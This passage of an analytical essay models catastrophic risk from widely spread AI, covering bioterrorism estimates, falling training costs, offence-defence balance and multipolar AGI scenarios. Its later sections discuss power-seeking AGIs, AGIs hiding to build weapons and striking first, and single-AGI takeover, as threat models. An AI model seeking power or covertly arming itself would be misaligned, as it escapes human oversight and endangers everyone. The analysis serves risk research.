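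If AI progress levels off and the technology for hiding improves at its recent pace, doubling every three years, the model gives an average of 0.17 undetected programmes in a decade. If that technology doubles every seven months, the average is 0.40. A crash effort to improve detection removes nearly all the risk in the slow case but lowers the average only to 0.39 in the fast case. Allison and Herzog then let attempts become up to four times as frequent when states can see that they would probably go undetected. In the fast case, this raises the average to 1.44, which means a 76 per cent chance of at least one undetected programme. Better detection then helps more, because it also deters attempts, but the average is still 0.90.

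The model is best treated as an aid to thinking rather than a forecast, as its authors intend. They score hiding and finding on an abstract scale, starting at 20 and 50, and have no precedent for how strongly states would respond to an opportunity. A secret weapons programme also falls far short of a nuclear war. But the mechanism is plausible, and it means that estimates based on today's rate of attempts could be too low if defences fell behind.

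### When the number of actors grows

The model so far assumes that E stays constant, which is unlikely if AI spreads the ability to do harm. Suppose that EP starts at 0.001, for example if 1,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance. The median lifetime is about 690 years if E stays constant, but about 9 years if E doubles every year. By then almost half a million people would be able to do the harm, and the risk in a single year would be close to one half.

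Cutting the starting risk tenfold raises the median survival time under annual doubling only from about 9 years to 12. Slowing the growth helps much more. If E doubles every five years instead of every year, the median rises to 33 years, even with the original starting risk. Doubling can't continue forever, since 23 doublings would turn 1,000 people into more than the world's population, but in this example the damage happens long before that. Whether E is growing nearly this fast depends on how many people AI makes capable, which experiments can partly measure.

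Sotos also leaves out learning. People may build better defences after failed attacks and near misses, so that P falls over time. If E doubles every year, P has to halve every year to keep the yearly risk constant, and a constant risk, however small, would almost certainly end civilisation eventually. If P falls faster than E grows, civilisation can have good odds of surviving this threat indefinitely. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The risks for all future years add up to only about 10 per cent, so civilisation has roughly a 90 per cent chance of never ending in this way.

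Defenders have learned in some past cases, though attackers learn too. Allison and Herzog describe how inspectors gained wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, and how the exposure of A.Q. Khan's smuggling network led to better tracking of trade and shipping. But these improvements came only after a failure, and a civilisation can't learn from an attack that destroys it.

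### Whether attempts succeed

In his plague example, Sotos treats making the germ as equivalent to ending civilisation. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) divides that step into several factors. Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, estimates how many people have the education and money to make a known virus, and how many of those would succeed in a laboratory and then overcome practical obstacles. Righetti then factors in the share who would try in a given year and the chance that a release grows into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths.

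Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could do it today, and that the chance of such an epidemic is 0.15 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. In a second scenario, future AI coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody adds new safeguards. The number of capable people then rises to 981,000 and the yearly risk to 1.0 per cent, with a range from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the estimates and gave somewhat lower ones, with a median yearly risk of 0.1 per cent without the coaching and 0.6 per cent with it.

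Righetti's 89,000 and Sotos's 180,000 are only superficially similar, because the two assume very different levels of danger per person. On Righetti's figures, each capable person has about a 1.7-in-100-million chance per year of causing an epidemic with 10,000 or more deaths. Sotos's figure is one in a million, about 60 times higher, and it is for the end of civilisation.

Most epidemics of this kind would fall far short of that. Righetti expects an average of 2.5 million deaths, while COVID-19 caused around 20 million excess deaths, which civilisation survived. Even with the AI coaching, civilisation would meet the survival constraint as long as no more than about one such epidemic in ten brought it down. That seems likely for the known viruses in Righetti's main estimates, but it is less clear for new ones that AI might help to discover, which more than triple the expected deaths in the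 model.

The historical record also suggests that many attempts fail early. Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by non-state groups and individuals to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 263 of which succeeded. Among attempts by individuals to get biological weapons, 10 of 48 succeeded. The true success rates may be lower, because failed plots are easier to miss. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, failed several times with biological agents before it turned to sarin, a nerve gas.

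A catastrophe need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the probability of a catastrophe from the probability, given a catastrophe, that humanity keeps or regains enough capacity and agency to avoid an existential outcome. Biological survival alone doesn't count as avoiding one. If humanity recovered from nine in ten catastrophes, someone who cared only about preventing permanent ruin could set the limit on the yearly risk of catastrophe ten times as high.

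Multiplying factors in this way works better for harms that happen often. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models ten criminal groups that each make 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4 per cent success rate and $0.8 million of harm per success, which gives an expected harm of $102 million a year. The same inputs imply that each group member brings in about $210,000 a year before costs, which the paper compares with the pay of cybersecurity professionals as a plausibility check. Nobody can make that kind of check on an estimate of how often civilisation ends. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar multiplication and adds a weight for how a developer releases a model, so the same capability can have a different expected harm if anyone can download the model.

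### Whether actors are independent

Terrorists copy one another and respond to the same events, so their attacks tend to cluster. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. If the average number of fatal attacks stays the same, clustering improves the odds of survival, because once one attack has ended civilisation, the others in its group make no difference. Suppose there were 0.18 fatal attacks a year on average, as with Sotos's 180,000 biologists, but they always came in groups of three. There would be only 0.06 groups a year, and civilisation's median lifetime would be more than 11 years instead of less than four.

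In practice, the average might rise. Copycats who would otherwise have done nothing add to it, and simultaneous attacks could overwhelm defences that can handle one at a time. Copies of one AI model raise a similar problem. A million copies with the same hidden flaw might all fail in the same circumstances, so counting them as a million independent actors would give the wrong answer.

The steps within a single attack aren't independent either. Someone who can make a virus is probably unusually capable or determined, and so has a better chance than most people at the other steps. Righetti allows for this with a rough upward adjustment. Skill and intent may also be correlated. Righetti assumes that biologists with a doctorate and laboratory training are ten times as likely to try as other science graduates, partly because people who expect to succeed have more reason to start. This is one reason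 why, in the model, AI coaching multiplies the number of capable people by eleven but the risk by only seven.

### Unequal actors

Sotos gives every actor the same P, but he argues that this assumption is "more general than it may seem". As long as nobody's P is above about 0.1, an actor three times as dangerous as the rest can count as three actors. This approximation is good but slightly overstates survival. Two actors with a P of 0.1 each leave civilisation an 81 per cent chance of surviving the year. If one has a P of 0.2 and the other zero, the average P is the same but the chance of survival is 80 per cent.

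A single very dangerous actor matters mostly because it raises the total risk. When Sotos gives one of the 2,755 billionaires a 15 per cent chance per year, the median lifetime drops from 251 years to 4.2. If the same total risk were spread evenly over all of them, the median would still be 4.5 years. A government that could find and stop the few most dangerous people would therefore gain far more than one that made everybody slightly less dangerous, but without central oversight it may not be able to find them.

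Sotos uses the same reasoning to argue that superintelligence hardly matters. Adding a superintelligence with an average P shortens the median lifetime by 28 days when there are already 3,000 capable biologists, and by less than seven hours when there are 30,000. He then imagines a superintelligence with a 5 per cent chance per year of ending civilisation, and points out that this is equivalent to adding 50,000 biologists.

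The argument depends on how many dangerous people there already are. With 180,000 of them, adding the murderous superintelligence cuts the median only from 3.9 years to 3.0, but with 3,000, it cuts the median from 231 years to 13. Counting a superintelligence as one more actor also leaves out what other people could do with it if they could download it. It could then raise both E and P. Sotos expects the same of narrower "savant" software, which is superhuman in only one or a few fields.

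### Uncertainty that all actors share

Treating a dangerous actor as several ordinary ones accounts for differences between actors, but not for uncertainty about P that applies to all of them at once, such as uncertainty about whether a civilisation-ending germ is possible. This shared uncertainty has the opposite effect on survival from differences between actors.

Suppose there are 100,000 capable actors, and P, the yearly chance that any one of them destroys civilisation, is equally likely to be two in a billion or two in ten million for all of them. Civilisation's chance of lasting a century is 98 per cent at the lower value and 14 per cent at the higher one, which average 56 per cent. Using the average P, about one in ten million, gives only 36 per cent. Over a thousand years, the average P gives a survival chance of about 1 in 24,000, while averaging the survival chances for the two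 values gives 41 per cent. A civilisation that survives its first century also has reason to think that P is the lower value, and its chance of surviving the second is 88 per cent.

Ignorance still isn't reassuring, because uncertainty raises expected survival only if the average P stays the same. People who guess at tiny probabilities often choose a middle value on a scale of powers of ten. In this example that would be two in 100 million, which gives an 82 per cent chance of lasting a century. Taking both possibilities into account would lower that estimate to 56 per cent.

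The odds of survival also depend on whether different dangers share the same unknowns. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) supposes that civilisations face several independent threats, and that the fraction that survives each one is equally likely to be anything from zero to one. The average chance of survival is then one half per threat, or 1 in 32 for five threats. This result depends heavily on how people divide up the threats. Splitting "engineered germs" into viruses and bacteria would halve the odds without any change in the world. If one unknown factor, such as government competence, set the same survival fraction for all five threats, the average chance of surviving them all would be 1 in 6.

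Some writers have used models like these to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when they seem to have so many places to live. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) argues that every species that reaches space soon destroys itself, when some individual designs a germ that kills everyone. Sotos's formula seems to support this only if every civilisation faces about the same risk, in which case about one in 10^24 would be left after 80 median lifetimes. If one in a thousand had a negligible risk, about one in a thousand would survive. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that self-destruction would have to be extremely reliable to explain the absence of visible aliens, and that even a 99 per cent rate would do little to explain it. The paper finds that, after fully accounting for the scientific uncertainties, there was always a substantial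 chance that humanity would be alone in the observable universe, so seeing no aliens is no reason for pessimism about human survival.

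## Models of how fast capability spreads and whether defence keeps up

The number of people who could do great harm with AI depends partly on what it costs to build a model that would help them. Training costs have fallen quickly. Training a program to label pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to introduce a simple model of who gets a new capability and when.

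### Access and performance

In the model, money turns into ability in two steps. A developer who invests i dollars gets b = f_h(i) arithmetic operations, where f_h describes how much computation the hardware delivers for the money. Those operations produce an AI model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a describes how efficient the training methods are. Combining the steps gives

p = f_a(f_h(i))

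Both functions improve over time. The computation AI chips provide per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better methods halved the computation needed for the ImageNet task about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these trends would cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year. The drop from $1,000 to $5 is a factor of about 3.8 a year.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders reach levels nobody has reached before.

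Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls tenfold each year. A company with $10 million can afford it after two years, and a small group with $1 million can afford it after three. By then, a leader who still spends $1 billion gets a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the start, so the small group is still three years behind. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will generally encounter dangerous capabilities first and others will get them later.

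A small team, rather than a leading developer, might be the first to build a dangerous specialised tool, because such tools can need far less computation than general models. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, needed only about a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A leading developer can also train a dangerous model without noticing what it can do, and find out only after the public has started using it.

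The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone has the same methods. But AI companies' investments rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leading companies have also become reluctant to publish their methods, and several design their own chips. All of this makes followers wait longer. The basic model also assumes that people can use only what they train themselves. Once someone publishes or steals a model's weights, followers no longer have to wait, so the lag of open-weight models depends on developers' decisions as well as on costs.

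### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers usually leave hardware prices aside and estimate how much less computation it takes each year to reach the same capability. The standard estimate has been that the computation needed falls threefold a year, based on a study by Anson Ho and colleagues covering 2012 to 2023. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho raises his best guess to about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

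*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, gives higher figures. The author took a series of scores on an index of AI benchmarks and, for each score, found the models that had reached it with the least computation so far. Between 2023 and 2025, the computation needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and about 60-fold by another.

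The next table shows how many years it would take, at each of these rates, for the cost of the $1 billion capability to fall to $1 million if cost fell as fast as the computation required. The number of years is the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the cost falls each year.

| Yearly fall | Where the figure comes from | Years until $1 billion becomes $1 million |
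|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 10.0 |
| 3-fold | Ho's earlier study | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 3.0 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, lower average | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, higher average | 1.7 |

If the computation that chips provide per dollar kept doubling every two years, the 6.3-year wait would fall to 4.8 years and the three-year wait to 2.6.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The MIRI post is about catch-up, meaning how few resources others need to reproduce what a leader has already done. Followers know it is possible, and they can train on a stronger model's answers. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger language model's abilities with about 3 per cent of the computation. Catch-up is the right measure for the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it depends on having a leader to copy, so followers would lose some of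 this help if leading companies kept their best models to themselves.

The estimates also depend heavily on the benchmark score and the method used. In the MIRI analysis, the yearly fall ranges from about twofold to 30,000-fold depending on the score. A reader of the MIRI post objected that such scattered results show that the method is unreliable, and that developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the tests, but still forecast a fall of about thirteenfold over the following year for one score. Epoch AI lists three estimates from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), sixfold, tenfold and twentyfold, each calculated differently. Threefold now looks like too low an estimate of the yearly fall for catching up, but the evidence can't show whether the real figure is nearer fivefold or fiftyfold.

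Small projects may benefit less than these figures imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the past decade's gains to a few inventions that help more as training runs get bigger. The largest was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. For a tiny run of 10^16 operations, better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain in ten years, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 operations, so this finding applies more to hobbyists than to companies with a few million dollars to spend.

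Better training data has also made a large difference. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with publicly known methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and newer methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. The training runs used at most 10^19 operations and the tests were fairly easy, so larger models may have gained more. Progress from public datasets spreads easily because anyone can download them, unlike the data that companies commission for themselves.

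Recent evidence also suggests a strong performance effect. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures OpenAI published on how badly 13 of its models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. Since early 2026 the error has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. If the cause is spending or secret methods, OpenAI's lead over small developers is probably growing. But if the methods leak or others rediscover them, they will make catching up cheaper.

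Falling costs also undermine governments' ability to oversee advanced AI by monitoring the large computer clusters that train it. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that dangerous training runs would eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, or in the extreme case on a single consumer graphics chip. A run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1,000 after six years if costs fell tenfold each year, or after about twelve and a half years if they fell threefold each year, though nobody knows whether either trend can last that long.

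### When a leader's advantage protects everyone else

A leader's better model protects other people if it can prevent or undo what weaker models make possible, and if there is time to use it. Software is the favourable case because the leader can search widely used programs for flaws and have them fixed before anyone else has a model that can find them. The fixes still work after the leader loses its lead. But defenders have to finish before the capability spreads. In the earlier example, a defence that took two years to build would be ready in time if costs fell tenfold a year, but not if they fell sixtyfold a year.

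A developer's lead matters less as performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little to gain. Helping someone make a particular weapon may have a ceiling too. Once a model's advice is good enough, a better model adds little for the attacker, and smaller developers eventually reach the same level. The leader may still have an advantage because it can run many more copies of its model. That helps with defence if the work can be divided among the copies, as the search for software flaws can.

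Even a large lead in AI capability may not help defenders against an offence-dominant weapon. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still can't easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. Designing an antidote is a different problem from designing a toxic agent, and it may be much harder.

The leader must also be willing and allowed to defend others. Companies have little reason to do this for free, and some defences would require access to other people's networks or private messages. The leader must also be able to trust its own model. If the most advanced AI were uncontrollable, a responsible company would keep it switched off and so lose its best defensive tool. Meanwhile, falling costs would let less careful developers build the same kind of AI.

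### What happens when both sides get better tools

In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more, using ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws as examples. In both cases, growing investment favours attackers when both sides spend little and defenders when both spend a lot.

A simplified version of the cyber case shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance p of finding any one of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws it finds and the defender misses, which on average is 100 × p × (1 − p). The attacker has about one usable flaw if each side finds 1 per cent of them, 25 if each finds half, about one again at 99 per cent, and an average of 0.1 at 99.9 per cent. AI that improves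 both sides' search could therefore give attackers many more usable flaws before it reduces the number.

The good outcome depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find. If they leave one in ten of the known flaws unfixed, the attacker has about 11 usable flaws at the 99 per cent level instead of one. New software also brings new flaws. The result doesn't apply to every weapon. Pilz and colleagues note that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, and that missiles probably favour the attacker.

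The simplified case also assumes that the two sides can search equally well. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a reason to doubt this. The most powerful AI increasingly needs a lot of computation each time someone uses it, so defenders may be unable to afford the best models for everything they have to protect, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. If a thorough search of one system costs $1 million, a defender with 100 systems needs $100 million and the attacker needs $1 million.

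That cost is easier to bear when defenders share it. If 10,000 organisations use the same program and split the cost of a $1 million search for vulnerabilities, each pays $100, and a single fix protects them all. An organisation whose software nobody else uses has to pay for the whole search itself. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thinks defenders could gain more from AI than attackers because they can put delays and obstacles in an attacker's way. CSET says this depends on AI doing the work reliably and on defenders keeping up as vulnerabilities are discovered faster, and it considers the advantage "far from guaranteed".

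*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) builds on Garfinkel and Dafoe's work with a taxonomy of the factors that make AI more useful for harm or for protection. The taxonomy helps analysts check for missing factors. But to tell which side gains overall, they would also need to know how large each factor's effect is, and nobody has measured that for most weapons.

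### Whether defence costs outrun attack costs

Felix Choussat, who writes about AI and the spread of weapons, thinks that the vulnerable world hypothesis is probably correct and that defence can't be the main solution. Choussat argues that spending on defence has to grow exponentially as threats and attackers multiply, while attackers' spending grows only linearly because they can put everything into the least protected area. Starting two pandemics at once, for example, is much cheaper than preparing for several. Missile defence has the same problem, since an enemy can defeat costly interceptors by building more missiles or faster ones, or by hiding the bomb in a shipping container. Choussat accepts that defence wins in some fields, such as cryptography, but says it would have to win in all of them, because one cheap weapon that nobody can defend against would be enough to destroy civilisation.

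A simple model can test the claim about exponential growth. Suppose n threats each need their own defence. Without defence, each threat has a 10 per cent chance per year of devastating civilisation. Every $1 billion of yearly spending on a threat cuts its remaining risk tenfold. The goal is a total risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which gives civilisation about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century.

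| Number of threats | Highest tolerable yearly risk from each | Yearly spending on each | Total yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 10 | 0.01% | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| 100 | 0.001% | $4 billion | $400 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | $5 billion | $5 trillion |

The total cost of defending against n threats grows roughly as n log n, which is only a little faster than linear. Each threat needs its own defence, and each defence has to be better because the same total risk has to be divided among more threats, so the cost of each grows with the logarithm of n. If each new threat doubled the total cost instead, ten threats would cost about $1 trillion a year, and a hundred would cost far more than all the money in the world. Ten times as many attackers would add another $1 billion per threat.

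The result depends on how well defence spending works. If halving a risk always took twice as much money, the total cost would grow with the square of the number of threats, so ten times as many threats would cost a hundred times as much. That is much worse, but still not exponential. Costs could grow exponentially if every combination of threats needed its own defence, because ten threats have over a thousand combinations. Two simultaneous pandemics would compete for the same hospitals, as Choussat's example suggests, but preparing for both should take roughly twice the capacity, not a new kind of defence for every possible pair.

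Some assumptions in the table are too pessimistic. One defence can work against many threats, as clean indoor air does against most airborne germs. And if a fixed number of attackers choose among the available methods, more methods don't mean more attacks. Defenders then need to make every method equally hard, but the required difficulty doesn't rise as methods are added, so the total cost grows only in proportion to n.

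Choussat is right that defence can cost far more than attack, but that ratio alone doesn't determine whether defence is affordable. Societies spend much more on police than burglars spend on tools, and they can afford to because they are much richer. The $5 trillion in the last row is roughly 4 per cent of world output, which would be a huge but not impossible burden. Missile defence is a misleading comparison for small groups, because a rival state can answer each new interceptor with another missile and most terrorists can't. The comparison is much better for conflicts between states with advanced AI.

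Choussat's other point, about a single weapon with no defence, doesn't depend on how costs grow. Suppose one threat carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of ending civilisation, and no amount of money can reduce it. Even if defenders eliminated every other threat, civilisation would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Adding up average costs hides this risk, because even excellent protection against the other threats doesn't reduce it.

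Whether such a weapon exists is an open question, and nobody has yet made any of Choussat's candidates, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Even if one does, restricting AI isn't necessarily the only remedy, because a scarce ingredient can keep a weapon out of reach, as the scarcity of plutonium does for nuclear bombs. The worst case for a world without central oversight is a weapon that can't be defended against and needs no scarce ingredient.

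### Cyber and biological threats compared

Software attacks are the most similar to the threats in the table, which money can reduce. Defenders can attack their own systems as often as they like to find weaknesses, and a fix for one copy works for every copy. After many kinds of attack, they can restore what they lost from backups. Their main difficulty is getting fixes installed, especially on old machines that nobody maintains. Attackers need little beyond computers and skill, so governments and companies can cut off few of their supplies, and safety depends almost entirely on the defences.

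Defending against a germ is much harder once it is spreading. The germ copies itself, while people have to design, test and manufacture a vaccine and then give it to billions of others. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology" in a passage quoted in *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*. The strongest argument for trying anyway, which the same post makes, is that causing a pandemic would be much harder if everyone had ready access to vaccines and treatments. But these would have to exist before the attack or arrive very soon after it, and nobody can make a vaccine in advance against every germ someone might design.

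Biological attackers face obstacles that hackers don't, because they need laboratory equipment, materials and practical skill before they can release a pathogen. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, both of which could work even if everyone had the necessary knowledge. A technology can therefore be offence-dominant after release even though an attack is difficult to carry out overall. If AI coaching and cheap laboratory automation removed the earlier obstacles, society would have to rely on its weakest defence, responding to outbreaks.

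## Arguments about whether a balance among many powerful AIs would last

Like technical defences, a balance of power could keep widely held AI from ending in disaster. Powerful AIs, or the people who own them, might hold one another in check, as great powers sometimes have. Nobody has observed several superintelligences dealing with each other, so the arguments for and against such a balance are mostly informal.

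### If every AI obeys its owner

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, argued in 2024 that solving intent alignment might not save humanity. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The first AGIs will follow their owners' instructions, because this is easier to achieve than giving an AI good values of its own, and because the people who run AGI projects like power.
2. No early owner will stop everyone else from building AGI. Early AGIs will be too weak to do it cleanly, and an attempt could start a nuclear war.
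3. The number of people whose AGIs can improve themselves therefore keeps growing.
4. Any of these owners can tell an AGI to hide, build factories out of sight, and develop weapons until it has one that beats everybody's defences.
5. Whoever attacks first will probably win.
6. So sooner or later, some owner will strike first.

Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if they cooperated. People who play the game repeatedly can learn to cooperate, because a player who betrays the other can expect retaliation in the next round. Herd's version has a growing number of players and only one round, since the losers can't play again.

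Some readers saw a conflict between steps 2 and 5. If the first attack wins, an early owner could have used it to stop all the others. But if the attack can't stop new rivals from appearing, it doesn't achieve much. Herd's argument still holds if a decisive attack becomes possible only later, when AI is stronger, or if it would be so bloody that only a ruthless owner would try it. But step 5 is then a guess about future weapons, and one commenter doubted that attackers have such a large advantage outside biology.

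Another reader pointed out that every owner would have a superhuman adviser. If a race to strike first would obviously end badly for everyone, the advisers would warn their owners and suggest a deal. Good advice should prevent some wars that start by mistake. It would do less to stop an owner who understands the risk and prefers to gamble on ruling the world.

After the discussion, Herd concluded that none of the suggested solutions would work. He thinks humanity could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, but not indefinitely, unless they find a way to coordinate that nobody has yet proposed. He hopes that the first people to talk to a superhuman AI will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium on further AGI projects, share the benefits to win over other governments, and use their own AGI to enforce the ban. This plan would bring back central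 oversight, so Herd offers no way to survive for long without it.

### One AGI or many

Herd worries about obedient AIs with dangerous owners. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein instead consider AGIs that seek power for their own goals. What they call the polarity problem is the question of whether one such AGI or several will end up shaping the future. They suppose each new AGI has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values, and ask whether people would be safer with a single surviving AGI or a large population of AGIs.

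If a single AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being on humanity's side, then about a tenth of the AGIs in a large population would be. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the large population because the friendly AGIs could speak up for people. Even if most AGIs are unfriendly, people might gain some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. The next table shows the odds for three population sizes if each AGI's values are independent of the others'.

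| Number of AGIs | Friendly AGIs on average | Chance that at least one is friendly | Chance that at least a fifth are friendly | Chance that all are friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 | 65% | 26% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 100 | 10 | 99.997% | 0.2% | 1 in 10^100 |

Whether having more AGIs makes people safer depends on how the AGIs treat one another. If they bargain and each gets a share, one friendly AGI may be enough to protect people, and a hundred AGIs are much safer than one. If people need a fifth of the AGIs on their side, and each AGI has a one-in-ten chance of being friendly, ten are safer than one but a hundred are far worse, because the friendly share of a large population is nearly always close to a tenth. If any hostile AGI could destroy humanity by itself, all of them must be friendly, and a single AGI is by far the safest option. Kirk-Giannini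 and Goldstein warn that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AGIs, and that if such wars were likely enough, taking the risk on a single AGI could be safer.

The table's figures also hold only if each AGI's chance of being friendly is independent of the others. If all hundred were copies of one downloaded model and shared its values, the chance that at least one is friendly would be 10 per cent, not 99.997 per cent.

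Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model whether more than one AGI would survive. The leader can permanently disable a follower if

attack time < lag time + defence time

where the lag time is how far the follower's development trails the leader's. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 days, and the follower is 15 days behind. The follower is safe by day 18, and both survive. If the attack takes 6 days and the follower is 60 days behind, the leader wins before the follower can do anything. More AGI projects mean shorter lags, so in this model wide distribution makes it more likely that several AGIs survive.

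In a fuller version, the AGIs decide for themselves whether to attack. Each is more inclined to defend when it has more rivals and doesn't know who is ahead. An AGI that wants to rule alone has to beat all its rivals, and while it prepares its attack it risks losing everything to one that was further ahead. An attacker with an independent 90 per cent chance of beating each rival would have a 39 per cent chance of beating nine rivals and about a 1 in 34,000 chance of beating ninety-nine.

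### Deterrence among many

Having many rivals makes conquest harder but creates more ways for a war to start. A group of n actors contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, any of which could go to war. If every pair had a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the expected number of pairs going to war that year would be n(n − 1)/20,000.

| Actors | Pairs | Yearly chance of at least one war |
|---|---|---|
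| 2 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.45% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 39% |

The nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, but most of these have no serious quarrel, and alliances reduce the number of hostile pairs further. Still, two governments can learn each other's habits and install a hotline, while a hundred owners of powerful AI could hardly each do this with all the others.

Wars can also start by accident. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines a "flash war" between two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons. Each promises to annihilate the other if attacked. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening, and the war that follows kills everyone. In one version the system retaliates automatically, and in the other people make the decision but have orders to trust the system. Critch argues that a false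 alarm is deadly only because each side relies on threats of annihilation, though more reliable sensors would help. Every additional pair that relies on such threats adds another chance of a false alarm.

Deterrence also requires the victim to know who attacked. A rational attacker holds back if

chance of punishment × cost of punishment > gain from attacking

Attacks are harder to deter when many actors could have carried them out. If there are only two actors, the victim knows who attacked, but if there are a hundred, it has ninety-nine suspects, and an engineered germ or a piece of malicious software may be hard to trace. If the chance of punishment falls from certainty to one in ten, the punishment has to be ten times as severe to deter the same attack. A victim that retaliates on weak evidence may hit an innocent party, and a third party could stage an attack to make two rivals fight.

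The best reply is that everyone else would unite against an aggressor. The economist Robin Hanson makes a version of this argument in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). A coalition that seizes other people's property by force has to worry that the next seizure will be easier and will target some of its own members. Hanson thinks this fear and the threat of punishment explain why people rarely start violent revolutions better than kindness does, and that both would work on AIs too. This is a good reason to expect restraint from actors who have a lot to lose. But the defenders still have to identify the aggressor and survive the first attack, and they can't deter people who are willing to die.

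The danger therefore depends on what an attacker wants. Having many rivals protects against someone who wants to rule, because ruling requires beating all the others, but not against someone who only wants to destroy or against a false alarm, because one successful attack may be enough. Deterrence is thus most promising among a few states that know each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence for that setting. Even among states, scholars disagree about whether more powers mean more danger. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* questions the common view that the United States is better off with one great rival than with several.

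### Why rivals might fail to make a deal

War is wasteful, so rivals should usually prefer a deal. Suppose two AIs both want resources worth 100. The stronger would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and each side would use up resources worth 10 in the fighting. On average, a war would leave the stronger with 50 (60 − 10) and the weaker with 30 (40 − 10). Any agreement that gives the stronger between 50 and 70, and the weaker the rest, is better for both.

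Political scientists have two standard explanations for why rational rivals fight instead of reaching an agreement. They may have private information about their strength and a reason to bluff, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the agreement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would arise between AGIs. If the leading AGI keeps getting stronger, a trailing one gains little from concessions, because the leader can accept them and attack later. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects the same problems between AIs and people, partly because AI abilities are hard to measure and people can't see how an AI reaches its decisions.

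This seems to clash with the earlier finding that uncertainty about who is ahead discourages attacks, but the AGIs in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model can't bargain. Secrecy may make an attacker hesitate when no deal is possible, but it can also prevent a deal that would have kept the peace.

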